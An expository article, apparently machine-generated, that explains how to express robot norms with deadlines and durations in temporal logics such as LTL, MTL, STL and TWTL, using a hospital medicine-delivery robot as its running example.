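# Norms with Deadlines and Durations in Temporal Logic for Robots

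## Norms, traces and the language of time

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do, and the agent can break it. Many norms for robots concern time, such as bringing something within ten minutes, staying quiet until morning, or reporting a delay soon after it happens. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a situation changes over time. Computer scientists began using it in the 1970s to reason about programs, and roboticists now use it to specify what a robot should do and to compute plans that meet the specification. A program can check a record of the robot's behaviour against a norm written as a temporal formula and decide whether the robot complied.

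### A late delivery

A delivery robot on a hospital ward must follow three norms. It must deliver a medicine within 10 minutes of a request, keep quiet from lights-out until morning, and, if a delivery is late, tell a nurse within 2 minutes. In this example, time advances in steps of one minute. A request comes at minute 0, and the robot arrives with the medicine at minute 13.

The robot broke the delivery norm, and nothing in its motors or in the building stopped it. It cannot break a physical constraint such as a wall by driving through it, so nobody needs a rule for that case. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) explain the popularity of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, by the need to describe behaviour that is "illegal but nevertheless possible", which an ordinary problem specification rules out. They also report a consensus that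 agents in open systems may decide to break a norm and accept the consequences. Some software frameworks, such as ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions, prevent agents from violating norms, so the norms work as constraints.

Goals are harder to separate from norms, because a robot can also fail to reach a goal. The difference is in what happens after the failure. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines the basic planning problem as finding behaviour that guarantees a given formula. If no such behaviour exists, the designer has to revise the formula, change the robot or settle for a plan that comes close. When a robot violates a norm, the robot itself still has work to do. At minute 11 it has already missed the delivery deadline, but it must still bring the patient the medicine, tell a nurse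 about the delay and keep quiet in the corridor. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, build this into their planner by representing each norm as a formula with a weight. The robot may suspend a norm for a time step, with a penalty proportional to that weight.

### Traces and labels

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false in each state and that the logic does not divide into smaller statements. The ward example needs only *request*, *deliver*, *quiet*, *lights-out*, *morning* and *report*. A labelling function maps each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. A trace is the sequence of labelled states that the robot's behaviour produces. If we ignore noise and the time of night, the example trace has the label set {request} at minute 0, the empty set at minutes 1 to 12, and {deliver} at minute 13.

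The way behaviour is sampled affects whether a formula can detect a missed deadline. In the main definition that Tumova and colleagues give, the sequence gains a new entry only when some label changes. The late delivery then becomes {request}, {}, {deliver}, and a delivery at minute 3 produces the same sequence, so no formula over it could distinguish a prompt robot from a late one. They also mention reading the labels at fixed intervals instead. The ward example does that, with one state per minute, so a state's position in the trace gives its time in minutes.

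### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) states properties of traces. Its formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). "Or" (∨), "if … then" (→), eventually (F) and always (G) are abbreviations built from these. Whether a formula holds depends on the position *i* at which one reads it:

- X φ holds at *i* if φ holds at *i* + 1.
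- φ U ψ holds at *i* if ψ holds at some position *j*, with *j* at or after *i*, and φ holds at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- F φ, short for true U φ, holds at *i* if φ holds at *i* or at some later position.
- G φ, short for ¬F¬φ, holds at *i* if φ holds at *i* and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Since "eventually" includes the present, medicine that arrives in the same minute as the request counts as delivered.

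The logic goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which used only F and G, without next or until. Pnueli was thinking mainly of programs such as operating systems, which ideally never halt and are correct if they answer every request. His general model of states and transitions, however, explicitly extends to programs that drive robots. He expressed the answering of requests as G(p → F q), which means that whenever p is true, q will be true then or later. Tumova and colleagues still list this response pattern among the useful ones for robots. For the ward, it becomes G(request → F deliver).

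The example trace satisfies that formula, and would still satisfy it if the medicine came at minute 1,300. Pnueli noticed this gap. He asked whether a system that is going to respond will do so within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but set the question aside to treat the simpler properties first.

LTL formulas are read over infinite traces, but a night shift ends. LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013, keeps the operators and reads them over finite traces. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines X φ to require a next state in which φ holds, and φ U ψ to require that ψ holds by the last state. The paper's example is also a delivery robot. It must serve every request, and the rule G(low → X charge) requires it to charge in the step right after its battery runs low. If *low* is true in the last state, the robot has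 violated this rule, because no state remains in which to charge. A designer who finds this too strict can use a "weak" next, which *LeanLTL* (2025) defines as true at the end of a finite trace, where the ordinary or "strong" next is false.

The end of the trace also changes the meaning of "eventually". A finite trace that stops at minute 12 violates G(request → F deliver) because no delivery has occurred by then. The last state is in effect a deadline for every open request, but one unrelated to what the patient needs.

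### Adding the clock

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to the temporal operators. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, explain the timed until as follows: with an interval from *a* to *b*, the formula p U q holds at time *t* if q holds at some time between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*, and p holds continuously until then. Timed versions of F and G follow as before. Write F≤10 φ for "φ holds at some moment from now up to and including 10 minutes from now", and G≤10 φ for "φ holds at every such moment". The delivery norm becomes

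G(request → F≤10 deliver).

To evaluate the formula on the example trace, work from the inside outwards. Assume for simplicity that the trace ends with the delivery.

| Minute | 0 | 1–2 | 3–12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | true | false | false | false |
| deliver | false | false | false | true |
| F deliver | true | true | true | true |
| F≤10 deliver | false | false | true | true |
| request → F≤10 deliver | false | true | true | true |

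At minute 0, the window of F≤10 covers minutes 0 to 10 and contains no delivery. F≤10 deliver first becomes true at minute 3, whose window reaches the delivery at minute 13. The implication is false only at minute 0, the only state with a request. At minutes 1 and 2 it is true because there is no request. The outer G requires the implication to hold at every position, so the trace violates the norm. If plain F replaces F≤10, the implication holds at every position and the trace satisfies the untimed formula.

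When a trace has one state per minute, MTL is more convenient than LTL but no more expressive. F≤10 deliver abbreviates the LTL formula deliver ∨ X(deliver ∨ X(…)), which has ten nested nexts. If the robot sampled the ward once a second, the formula would need 600. Intervals become necessary over timed words, in which each set of labels has its own timestamp, as Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification*. The late delivery is then the timed word ({request}, 0), ({deliver}, 13), which records the thirteen-minute delay without any entries in between.

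### Adding measurements

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, applies time-bounded operators to real-valued signals such as noise, distance or speed. Its basic formulas compare a function of the signal with a threshold. If the ward sets a limit of 40 decibels, *quiet* becomes the condition 40 − noise ≥ 0, and the value of 40 − noise can later serve as a score for how far below the limit the robot stayed. The rest of the logic works as in MTL, except that time is now continuous.

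Maler and Ničković developed the logic to check simulated electronic circuits, and one of their examples joins a deadline to a duration. A signal *x* must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, *x* must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300. The second requirement, in the notation above, is

G(trigger rises → F≤600 G≤300 (|x| < 1)).

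A norm such as "be silent within a minute of lights-out and stay silent for an hour" has the same shape.

Continuous time raises small questions of wording that are easy to miss when time is counted in minutes. In the definition that Tumova and colleagues use, φ in a timed φ U ψ must hold from the starting moment. Maler and Ničković use a strict version, in which φ need only hold after that moment. Under the strict version, a beep at the exact instant of lights-out is not a violation. The difference will rarely matter to a patient, but two programs that check the same robot against the same printed formula could give different results.

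The richer language is also harder to compute with. Tumova and colleagues point out that checking a system against an LTL formula, or computing a plan from one, is generally decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. For STL these problems are generally undecidable. They describe MTL as a compromise, since it has explicit time and still permits methods that search finite graphs. MTL is usually enough for a delivery deadline, where the events are discrete and only their timing is in question. The noise limit is a better reason to use STL.

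### When a violation becomes visible

A nurse can hear of a late delivery within 2 minutes only if the robot can tell, at some definite moment, that the delivery is late. Whether such a moment exists depends on the formula. The relevant distinction is between safety properties, which informally rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen sooner or later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact for infinite traces:

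- A property is a *safety* property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
- A property is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

The finite beginning in the definition of safety is called a "bad prefix", a term that *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits to Kupferman and Vardi. "Keep quiet always" is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are those that contain a noise. Alpern and Schneider give guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually receives an answer, as an example of liveness. The robot may still arrive however long the patient has waited, so no one can show at any finite moment that the robot has violated G(request → F deliver).

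A deadline lets a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, detect that a delivery is late. Suppose the monitor gives one of the three verdicts that Bollig describes: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and "?" otherwise. For F≤10 deliver, read from the request, the verdict is "?" from minute 0 to minute 9. It becomes false when minute 10 passes without a delivery, and the two minutes for telling a nurse can start then. The delivery at minute 13 doesn't change the verdict, because a verdict of true or false is permanent. For F deliver, which has no deadline, the verdict stays "?" until minute 13 and then becomes true. If the robot had never made the delivery, the verdict would have stayed "?" forever.

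The full norms, with their outer G, differ even more sharply. G(request → F≤10 deliver) is a safety property. A monitor can never confirm that it holds for all time, since a later delivery may be late, but it will detect the first violation. A monitor can neither confirm G(request → F deliver) nor detect a violation of it, because any finite record of the ward has some continuations that satisfy the formula and others that violate it. The unbounded formula may be fine as a description of good service, but it is close to useless as a norm for a robot when traces have no end.

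Monitoring the deadline has two practical requirements. First, time must keep advancing, which Bollig ensures by considering only infinite timed words whose timestamps grow without bound. Second, the monitor must track time even when no events arrive. If it runs only when an event arrives, it will process the request at minute 0 and nothing more until the medicine comes at minute 13, so it will detect the violation three minutes after it became certain at minute 10. A robot that must report lateness therefore needs a timer or a regular tick as well as a log of events.

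Some timed norms combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is their example of a formula that needs both parts. On the ward, *quiet* U *morning* forbids noise before morning and also requires that morning comes. The robot is responsible only for the silence. If a finite trace stops at 3 a.m., the formula is false even if the robot never made a sound, so a designer who wants to judge the robot alone should drop the second requirement and write (*quiet* U *morning*) ∨ G *quiet*.

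### Automata, decision processes and policies

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one label set at a time. It has an initial state, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and label set, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. An automaton for the delivery norm, at one step per minute, needs a state for "no open request", ten states that count the minutes since the oldest open request, and a state for "violated" that it never leaves. For infinite traces, Tumova and colleagues use Büchi automata, which accept a trace if some run over it visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton.

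A Markov decision process (MDP) models a robot whose actions have uncertain results. Kasenberg and Scheutz define it by a finite set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the ward model, calling the lift might bring it within a minute with probability 0.7 and leave the robot waiting with probability 0.3. Most MDPs also include a reward, a number the robot receives at each step. A labelled MDP adds a labelling function, so each path through the model yields a trace.

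A policy determines what the robot does next. A stationary policy assigns a probability to each available action based only on the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history of states and actions. For example, a robot in front of a slow lift might reasonably wait at minute 2 and take the ramp at minute 9. If the model's state records only the robot's position, a stationary policy must give each action the same probability at both times.

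A discount factor, usually written γ, is a number at least 0 and less than 1 that sets how much later rewards and penalties count. The planner multiplies a reward or penalty *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9 and one step per minute, a penalty of 1 counts as about 0.35 at minute 10 and about 0.25 at minute 13. Discounting keeps the total finite over an endless run, but it also reduces the weight of a postponed penalty, so when the designer penalizes the robot for a missed deadline can affect which plan comes out best.

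## Writing obligations with deadlines and durations as formulas

The ward robot keeps its delivery norm by bringing the medicine once, at any minute up to the tenth, but to keep the quiet norm it must be silent at every minute of the night. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) base a typology of deadlines on this difference. The delivery is an achievement obligation, whose content must come true at least once before a deadline, while the silence is a maintenance obligation, whose content must hold at every moment until a deadline. The typology also distinguishes whether the norm obliges or permits, whether a sanction follows a violation, and whether the duty survives its deadline. Of the sixteen combinations of these four distinctions, nine make sense.

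*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) adds the punctual obligation, which the agent must meet at the moment that triggers it. An Australian telecommunications code has examples of all three types. A supplier has a punctual obligation to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone. If the complaint comes by email, the supplier has two working days to acknowledge it, so the same duty becomes an achievement obligation. While a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved, the supplier must not take credit management action over that amount. This is a maintenance obligation, as prohibitions often are, because refraining from something means keeping its negation true.

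### Compliance formulas and their negations

Let b be the trigger of a norm, a its content and d its deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, write each type of norm as a formula that is true exactly when the agent complies. They also need the release operator (R), where φ R ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). It requires ψ to hold up to and including the first moment when φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. Negating a compliance formula gives the violation specification, which is true when the agent has broken the norm.

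| Obligation | Compliance formula | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(b → a) | F(b ∧ ¬a) |
| Achievement | G(b → (a R ¬d)) | F(b ∧ (¬a U d)) |
| Maintenance | G(b → (d R a)) | F(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)) |

The achievement formula reads oddly at first, because a R ¬d seems to forbid the deadline from arriving. As a test on traces it works: d may not become true until a has happened. Its negation takes four steps:

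1. Start from ¬G(b → (a R ¬d)).
2. "Not always" means "at some point not", which gives F ¬(b → (a R ¬d)).
3. An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side false, which gives F(b ∧ ¬(a R ¬d)).
4. By the definition of release, ¬(a R ¬d) is ¬a U ¬¬d, which gives F(b ∧ (¬a U d)).

Similarly, in the maintenance case, ¬(d R a) becomes ¬d U ¬a. For the late delivery, let *time-up* become true at minute 11, the first minute that is too late. *Deliver* is false at every minute from 0 to 10, so ¬*deliver* U *time-up* holds when the request is made, and the violation specification is true.

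All three compliance formulas are safety properties, since a finite beginning of the trace is enough to make each violation specification true. The violation specification is the better place to attach a penalty because it is true only after a breach, whereas a compliance formula is also true of a shift on which nobody requests anything. Neither the compliance column nor the violation column has a counterpart to the monitor's verdict "?" at minute 7, when the robot still has time. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), which extends a framework for usage-control policies, calls an obligation "not satisfied" at this stage.

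Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) considers plain G for maintenance obligations and plain F for achievement obligations. Without a d, G would keep the robot silent forever and F would let it deliver at any time. The structure of the formula is also easy to get wrong. In describing earlier work, Governatori and colleagues write "φ should occur before δ" as the obligation φ U δ. Under the ordinary until, that would require the robot to deliver at every minute before the deadline.

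### Events and clocks

In these formulas, d is an atomic proposition, so it suits a deadline set by an event, such as the start of the doctor's round. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, contrast a seller who must hand over a receipt before the buyer leaves the store with a customer who must pay within 10 days of the invoice. They write a norm with a clock deadline as a triple (c, φ, ttf). If c holds now, the agent must achieve φ before the "time to fulfil", ttf, has passed. A ttf of zero gives a punctual obligation, such as having the hotel entrance unlocked when a client is standing at it.

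All open requests share an event deadline, because the doctor's round starts for every patient at once, but each request has its own clock deadline. If requests come at minutes 0 and 4, the robot's time runs out at minutes 10 and 14, so a single proposition *time-up* cannot mark both deadlines. The designer can give each request its own timer, or use F≤10, which measures time from the position of the request. The doctor may also never come, whereas minute 10 always arrives as long as time advances.

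### A deadline operator in branching time

An LTL formula judges one trace. Computation tree logic (CTL) instead describes a tree of possible futures, and its formulas begin with A, "on every future", or E, "on some future". Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, use it to define an operator O(a ≤ d), the obligation of an agent to achieve a before d. They add a proposition Viol, true at moments when the agent is in violation, and an operator that can be written stit(a), for "the agent sees to it that a". Acting takes one time step, so if stit(a) holds now, a holds at the next moment. Their simple definition is

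O(a ≤ d) = ¬E(¬stit(a) U (d ∧ ¬Viol)).

In other words, if the deadline arrives in any possible future and the agent has not yet acted, there is a violation at that moment. The until part has nearly the same form as the achievement violation ¬a U d, but it adds Viol, which lets a designer state what should happen after a breach.

Dignum and colleagues found a flaw in this definition. If the robot will deliver before noon on every future, the formula is true because no future reaches noon without a delivery, so the robot has an obligation that nobody imposed. They attribute this to the missing causal link between failing to act and being in violation. Their causal definition therefore requires that the deadline comes on every future and that no violation precedes it. If the agent acts in time, Viol must stay false from then on, and if not, Viol must be true from the deadline on.

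The causal definition still produces the unwanted obligation in a model where, on every future, the robot delivers before noon, noon comes, and Viol is never true. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) uses the example of rent to point out that the permanence of Viol also causes trouble with repeated duties. On the ward, a punctual delivery at 9:00 would require Viol to be false for the rest of time, and a late one at 14:00 would require it to be true, so the model cannot contain both obligations.

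Dignum and colleagues suggest giving each obligation its own identifier, so that each month's rent has its own violation. But they note that if a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying for conferences refer to unrelated violations, the logic no longer captures the conflict between them. Mellema and Dignum label a violation with the norm, the agent, the time from which the conduct counted as a violation and the time of the violation itself. A robot that makes forty deliveries a shift would be hard to manage without some label of this kind.

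### Conditional norms with sanctions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, make the sanction part of the norm. A conditional obligation is a tuple (b, O(a), d, s) of condition, content, deadline and sanction, and a conditional prohibition is a tuple (b, P(a), d, s). The ward's norms become (*request*, O(*deliver*), *time-up*, *late*) and (*lights-out*, P(*noise*), *morning*, *noisy*). Once b has been true, the norm stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if b becomes false in the meantime. The sanction is an atomic proposition that becomes true in the violating state. One special sanction deletes the whole run from the model, which makes the norm a constraint that the robot cannot break.

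The formula for violations uses the past operator "since". A state violates the obligation if d holds there, a does not, and b either holds there or held in an earlier state, with neither a nor d in between. The printed formula has a small error. Its "since" also covers the present state and so requires d to be false there, which contradicts the condition that d holds. The "since" has to start one state earlier.

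A norm lapses in the state after its violation unless its condition is true again. If *lights-out* is true only at the minute when the lights go out, one crash in the corridor at 1 a.m. ends the prohibition, and the robot can make noise until morning without further sanction. If *lights-out* is true all night, the norm comes back into force a minute later, and a second noise after that is another violation.

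With sanctions in the model, the designer can ask whether the robot can reach a goal without incurring more than a stated set of them. Alechina and colleagues prove that this question is PSPACE-complete for a single agent. An algorithm can answer it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, but the known methods can take exponential time.

### At the instant of the deadline

If the robot arrives in the same state in which d becomes true, the delivery is late under the release form. The until operator does not require its left side to hold in the state where its right side holds, so ¬a U d is true. To count the delivery as on time, a designer can write the violation as F(b ∧ (¬a U (d ∧ ¬a))) and compliance as G(b → (a R (a ∨ ¬d))).

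Published encodings differ on this point. In the rules of Governatori and colleagues, a violation occurs if the obligation is still in force at the deadline, and fulfilling an obligation removes it only from the next instant. Payment at the deadline instant is therefore late. Their invoice example avoids this by checking for a violation at day 31 for a 30-day term, just as *time-up* above becomes true at minute 11.

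In contrast, the operator O(a ≤ d) accepts content that comes true at the same time as the deadline, provided that the agent acted one step before. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, also accept it, because they require only that no deadline state comes before the state where the content holds. Alechina and colleagues accept it in their definition of a violation, which requires a to be false at the deadline. But the formula they later use to count sanctions is F(b ∧ (¬a U d)), the same as the violation specification in the table above, and it counts this case as a violation.

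| Encoding of an achievement obligation | a first true at the deadline instant | Neither a nor d ever true |
|---|---|---|
| Release form, Neufeld and colleagues | late | no violation |
| Rules of Governatori and colleagues | late | no violation |
| Alechina and colleagues, definition | in time | no violation |
| Alechina and colleagues, counting formula | late | no violation |
| Dignum and colleagues, simple definition | in time | no violation |
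| Dignum and colleagues, causal definition | in time | no such obligation can exist |
| Colombo Tosatto and colleagues | in time | violation |
| Hindriks and van Riemsdijk | in time | cannot arise with a clock |

Neither convention is wrong, but with one state per minute they differ by a whole minute. If *time-up* becomes true at minute 10, a delivery at minute 10 is late under the release form but on time under F≤10 *deliver*.

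The same problem arises at the end of a maintenance obligation. The formula *morning* R *quiet* also requires silence in the first state of the morning, whereas the earlier formula (*quiet* U *morning*) ∨ G *quiet* and the conditional prohibition do not.

A request can also arrive in the same state as the deadline. Under the release form, the robot then violates the obligation immediately, even if it delivers in that state. Dignum and colleagues defend this result for their own operator by arguing that an agent needs time to decide and act. This would still be harsh on a robot that receives a request just as the doctor's round begins.

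### Missing deadlines and early deliveries

If d never comes, a R ¬d is true whether or not the robot delivers. Dignum and colleagues describe three ways to treat an obligation with an impossible deadline: it cannot exist, it exists but has no force, or the agent must still comply at some point, however late. The release form gives an obligation without force. A duty that remains even if the doctor never comes can be written as ¬d U a, which is true only if a happens and d does not happen before it. But this formula adds a liveness requirement, and a monitor cannot detect a violation of that requirement as long as the doctor stays away.

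Colombo Tosatto and colleagues avoid undecided cases by assuming that the last state of a trace always counts as a deadline. If a shift ends six minutes after a request that the robot has not yet fulfilled, the trace then contains a violation, even though the robot had four minutes left. Under the release form, there would be no violation. On a real ward, the request should pass to the next shift, so the trace being judged should not end with the first one.

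If the robot brought the medicine at minute −5, before anyone asked, that *deliver* would not count, because all the compliance formulas are evaluated forward from the trigger. Governatori calls an obligation preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it is in force, and non-preemptive otherwise. The obligation to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, since nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. An example of a preemptive obligation comes from an Australian money-laundering statute, which requires some currency movements to be reported at any time before they take place.

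A designer can often handle the early delivery by choosing a different proposition. *Deliver* is true for only one minute, while *has-medicine* describes a lasting condition. If the patient already has the medicine when the request is made, *has-medicine* R ¬*time-up* is true immediately. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk build this into their semantics, so a norm creates no obligation if its content already holds.

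The lasting proposition *has-medicine* may be true because a nurse fetched the medicine. Dignum and colleagues ask whether an agent complies when someone else, or accident, brings about the required result, and they use stit(a) to tie the result to the agent. That is sensible for authorship or punishment, but it could be dangerous for medicine, since a robot that must see to the delivery itself would bring a second dose. The ward's obligation should therefore require only *has-medicine*, and the ward should keep a separate record of who did the work.

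### Several requests at once

Suppose the same patient asks at minute 0 and again at minute 4. Under G(*request* → F≤10 *deliver*), one delivery at minute 8 satisfies both requests. A single delivery at minute 12 is in time for the second request but late for the first, so the trace violates the norm.

When the deadline is an event, overlapping requests expire at the same time, and Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that a checker then needs to examine only one interval. For an achievement obligation, it examines the interval that starts later, because anything that happens in that interval also happens in the longer one. For a maintenance obligation, it examines the interval that starts earlier, because a condition that holds throughout that interval also holds throughout the shorter one.

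If the requests come from different patients, one delivery must not satisfy both. The requests are distinct in the formula only if they have different labels, so the designer needs separate *request* and *deliver* propositions and a copy of the norm for each bed.

Repeated triggers may also be meant to move the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a fire alarm that obliges everyone to leave a building within 10 minutes. If the alarm keeps ringing, the deadline should stay at 10 minutes after the first ring. If a person announces that everyone must leave within 10 minutes and repeats the announcement 2 minutes later, the deadline arguably becomes 2 minutes later. Their framework lets one norm block another in the first case and cancel it in the second.

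The formula G(b → F≤10 a) behaves like the alarm. Each ring adds a requirement, but none removes the earliest one. To let a new announcement replace the old, one can write

G(announce → (leave ∨ X F≤9 (leave ∨ announce))).

The formula needs the next operator, because without it the current announcement would satisfy its own requirement. Even with it, someone who repeats the announcement every 9 minutes can postpone the deadline forever without violating the formula. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out by requiring every chain of postponements to be finite.

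### Durations and time windows

Suppose the robot must also wait at the bedside for 5 minutes while the patient takes the medicine. "From the request, stay for 5 minutes" is G(*request* → G≤5 *bedside*), which covers six states, at minutes 0 to 5. "Stay for 5 minutes, starting within 10" is G(*request* → F≤10 G≤5 *bedside*), which allows the wait to last until minute 15. If the wait must be over by minute 10, the formula is G(*request* → F≤5 G≤5 *bedside*). An instruction such as "spend 5 minutes with the patient within 10 minutes" could mean either of the last two formulas, and a robot that stays from minute 8 to minute 13 satisfies only the one with F≤10.

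Time window temporal logic (TWTL), which Vasile, Aksaray and Belta describe in *Time Window Temporal Logic* (2016), has operators made for such tasks:

- The hold operator, as in H⁵ *bedside*, requires the robot to stay at the bedside for 5 time units.
- The within operator, as in [H⁵ *bedside*]^[0,10], requires the robot to complete the enclosed task inside the window from 0 to 10.
- Concatenation, written with a dot, puts one task immediately after another.

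The window encloses the whole task, so [H⁵ *bedside*]^[0,10] corresponds to F≤5 G≤5 *bedside*, and the generous reading needs the window [0,15]. A formula is infeasible if its window is shorter than the task inside it, and a program can catch this mistake by comparing the two lengths. Concatenation keeps a sequence of tasks readable. *Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications* (2020) gives the example of avoiding region C from time 0 to 5 and immediately afterwards servicing A and then B for 2 time units, each within its own window.

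Hold and G≤5 differ when a trace ends early. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) defines a hold of d steps as satisfied only if the trace lasts at least that long. But G≤5 *bedside* is true of a trace that stops after 2 minutes at the bedside, because the robot is never elsewhere in that trace. The hold operator is therefore better for expressing a minimum wait.

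Some norms limit a duration instead of requiring one. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who may keep a negative balance for at most 30 consecutive days. A similar corridor rule lets the robot block the way for at most 5 minutes at a stretch. On an infinite trace this is G F≤5 ¬*blocking*, which means that among any six consecutive states, the corridor is free in at least one. On a finite trace, the formula is false if the shift ends while the robot is blocking the corridor, even if it has only just stopped there.

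TWTL has no unbounded "always" operator. Every time window is finite, so one formula covers one delivery. A norm about all requests needs either a new formula for each request or LTL's G ("always") operator around the formula.

### From clock deadlines to automata

The nested next operators behind a clock deadline follow this rule: F≤0 a is a, and F≤n a is a ∨ X F≤(n−1) a. The rule also explains why the delivery automaton has ten counting states. If a request comes and the robot does not deliver in that minute, it must satisfy F≤9 *deliver* from the next state, then F≤8 *deliver* if it still has not delivered, and so on down to F≤0 *deliver*. Together with the states "no open request" and "violated", this gives n + 2 states for a bound of n steps.

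A second request does not make the automaton larger. If it comes at minute 4 and the robot has still not delivered, the old request leaves F≤5 *deliver* for the next state and the new one leaves F≤9 *deliver*. Any delivery that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so the automaton can drop the second. Srivathsan and Vishwanath (2026), in *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, use a similar idea for real-valued time. Their "obligations" are only subformulas that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. They show that merging redundant obligations keeps their number bounded if no interval is a single point.

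The number of states grows linearly with n but exponentially with the length of the printed formula, because adding one digit to a number can make it ten times as large. Sampling once a second instead of once a minute increases the 12 states to 602. The state counts of separate norms also multiply, so three beds with a counter each can produce up to 12³ = 1,728 combinations at one state per minute, and about 218 million at one per second.

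The automaton needs more states if the window opens some time after the request. Suppose the robot must come between 5 and 10 minutes after each request, perhaps because the pharmacy needs time to prepare the dose. A delivery then serves a request made 6 minutes earlier but not one made 2 minutes earlier, so the looser demand is no longer redundant. The automaton has to remember, for each of the last five minutes, whether a request came, which alone takes 2⁵ = 32 states.

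Tools for continuous time have a related problem. Srivathsan and Vishwanath report that, for an until operator with the interval from l to u, one of these tools, MightyL, generates a number of states exponential in 1 + ⌈l/(u − l)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This expression equals 1 for the window from 0 to 10 and 10 for the window from 9 to 10. A later tool, MightyPPL, avoids this exponential growth.

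A timed automaton has real-valued clocks that it can reset and compare with constants. It can represent the delivery norm with three states and one clock, whatever the bound. It starts the clock at the oldest open request and checks at delivery whether the clock exceeds 10.

TWTL offers another way to avoid counting up to a deadline. Vasile, Aksaray and Belta define a relaxation of a formula by replacing each window [a,b] with [a,b+τ], where each window has its own τ. *Decentralized Safe Reactive Planning under TWTL Specifications* notes that a single finite automaton can capture all relaxations of a formula. For one delivery, such an automaton needs only the states "not yet" and "delivered". It accepts the late trace at minute 13, which is 3 minutes after the written deadline, so τ = 3.

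## What temporal operators express that static rules cannot

A static rule's verdict depends only on the current state, not on how the robot reached it. The 40-decibel limit is a static rule, and so is any punctual obligation, because a program can check b → a in each state separately. In LTL, a static rule has the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operator. The delivery norm G(*request* → F≤10 *deliver*) is not equivalent to any formula of this form.

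### Two histories with the same last state

Suppose that at minute 10 the robot is waiting at the lift with the medicine, and no atomic proposition is true. Two different histories can end in this state:

- The patient asked at minute 0, and the robot has not delivered since.
- The patient asked at minute 7, and the robot has not delivered since.

In the first history the robot has broken the norm, because minute 10 was the last minute allowed. In the second it has until minute 17. A static rule must give both histories the same verdict because the state is the same, so its verdict is wrong for one of them. Adding the time of day to the state does not help, since both histories end at minute 10.

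The argument also applies to rules that tell the robot what to do. At minute 9, the robot in the first history must reach the bed within a minute, while in the second it can let a patient on a trolley take the lift first. A static rule can still guarantee the norm by being too strict, such as "Deliver in the same minute as the request", but no robot could get from the pharmacy to the bed that quickly.

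Many norms need only static rules. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a dialogue agent that follows instructions such as "Do not share my medical records". The speaker may later add an exception for her husband. Each norm applies only when its context holds at present, and the system uses time stamps only to let later norms override earlier ones. The norms can change, but none of them refers to time. An obligation in this system only makes an action permissible and never prompts the agent to act, so the agent cannot be late in fulfilling it.

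### Adding a timer

A static rule can tell the two histories apart if the state includes a timer for the oldest open request. The timer shows 10 in the first history and 3 in the second.

*Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám, 2010) proves that this works. Its clock works like the one in the timed automaton for the delivery norm, starting at the oldest open request and turning off at a delivery.

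The norm then becomes G(*clock* ≤ 10), a static rule over the enlarged state. If the robot keeps the norm, the clock never passes 10. The converse holds if every request eventually gets a delivery, a condition that matters only for runs in which time stays bounded. Lepri and colleagues used the method on a model of networked medical devices, in which a ventilator must not pause for more than two seconds at a time, and found a run that broke this rule.

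But the timer is an automaton under another name. A memory with finitely many values, a rule that updates it for each label set, and a list of values that count as violations together make up a deterministic automaton. "Off" is the state "no open request" from the delivery automaton, the values 0 to 9 are its ten counting states, and a value of 10 without a delivery is "violated". (The test *clock* ≤ 10 detects the same breach one tick later.)

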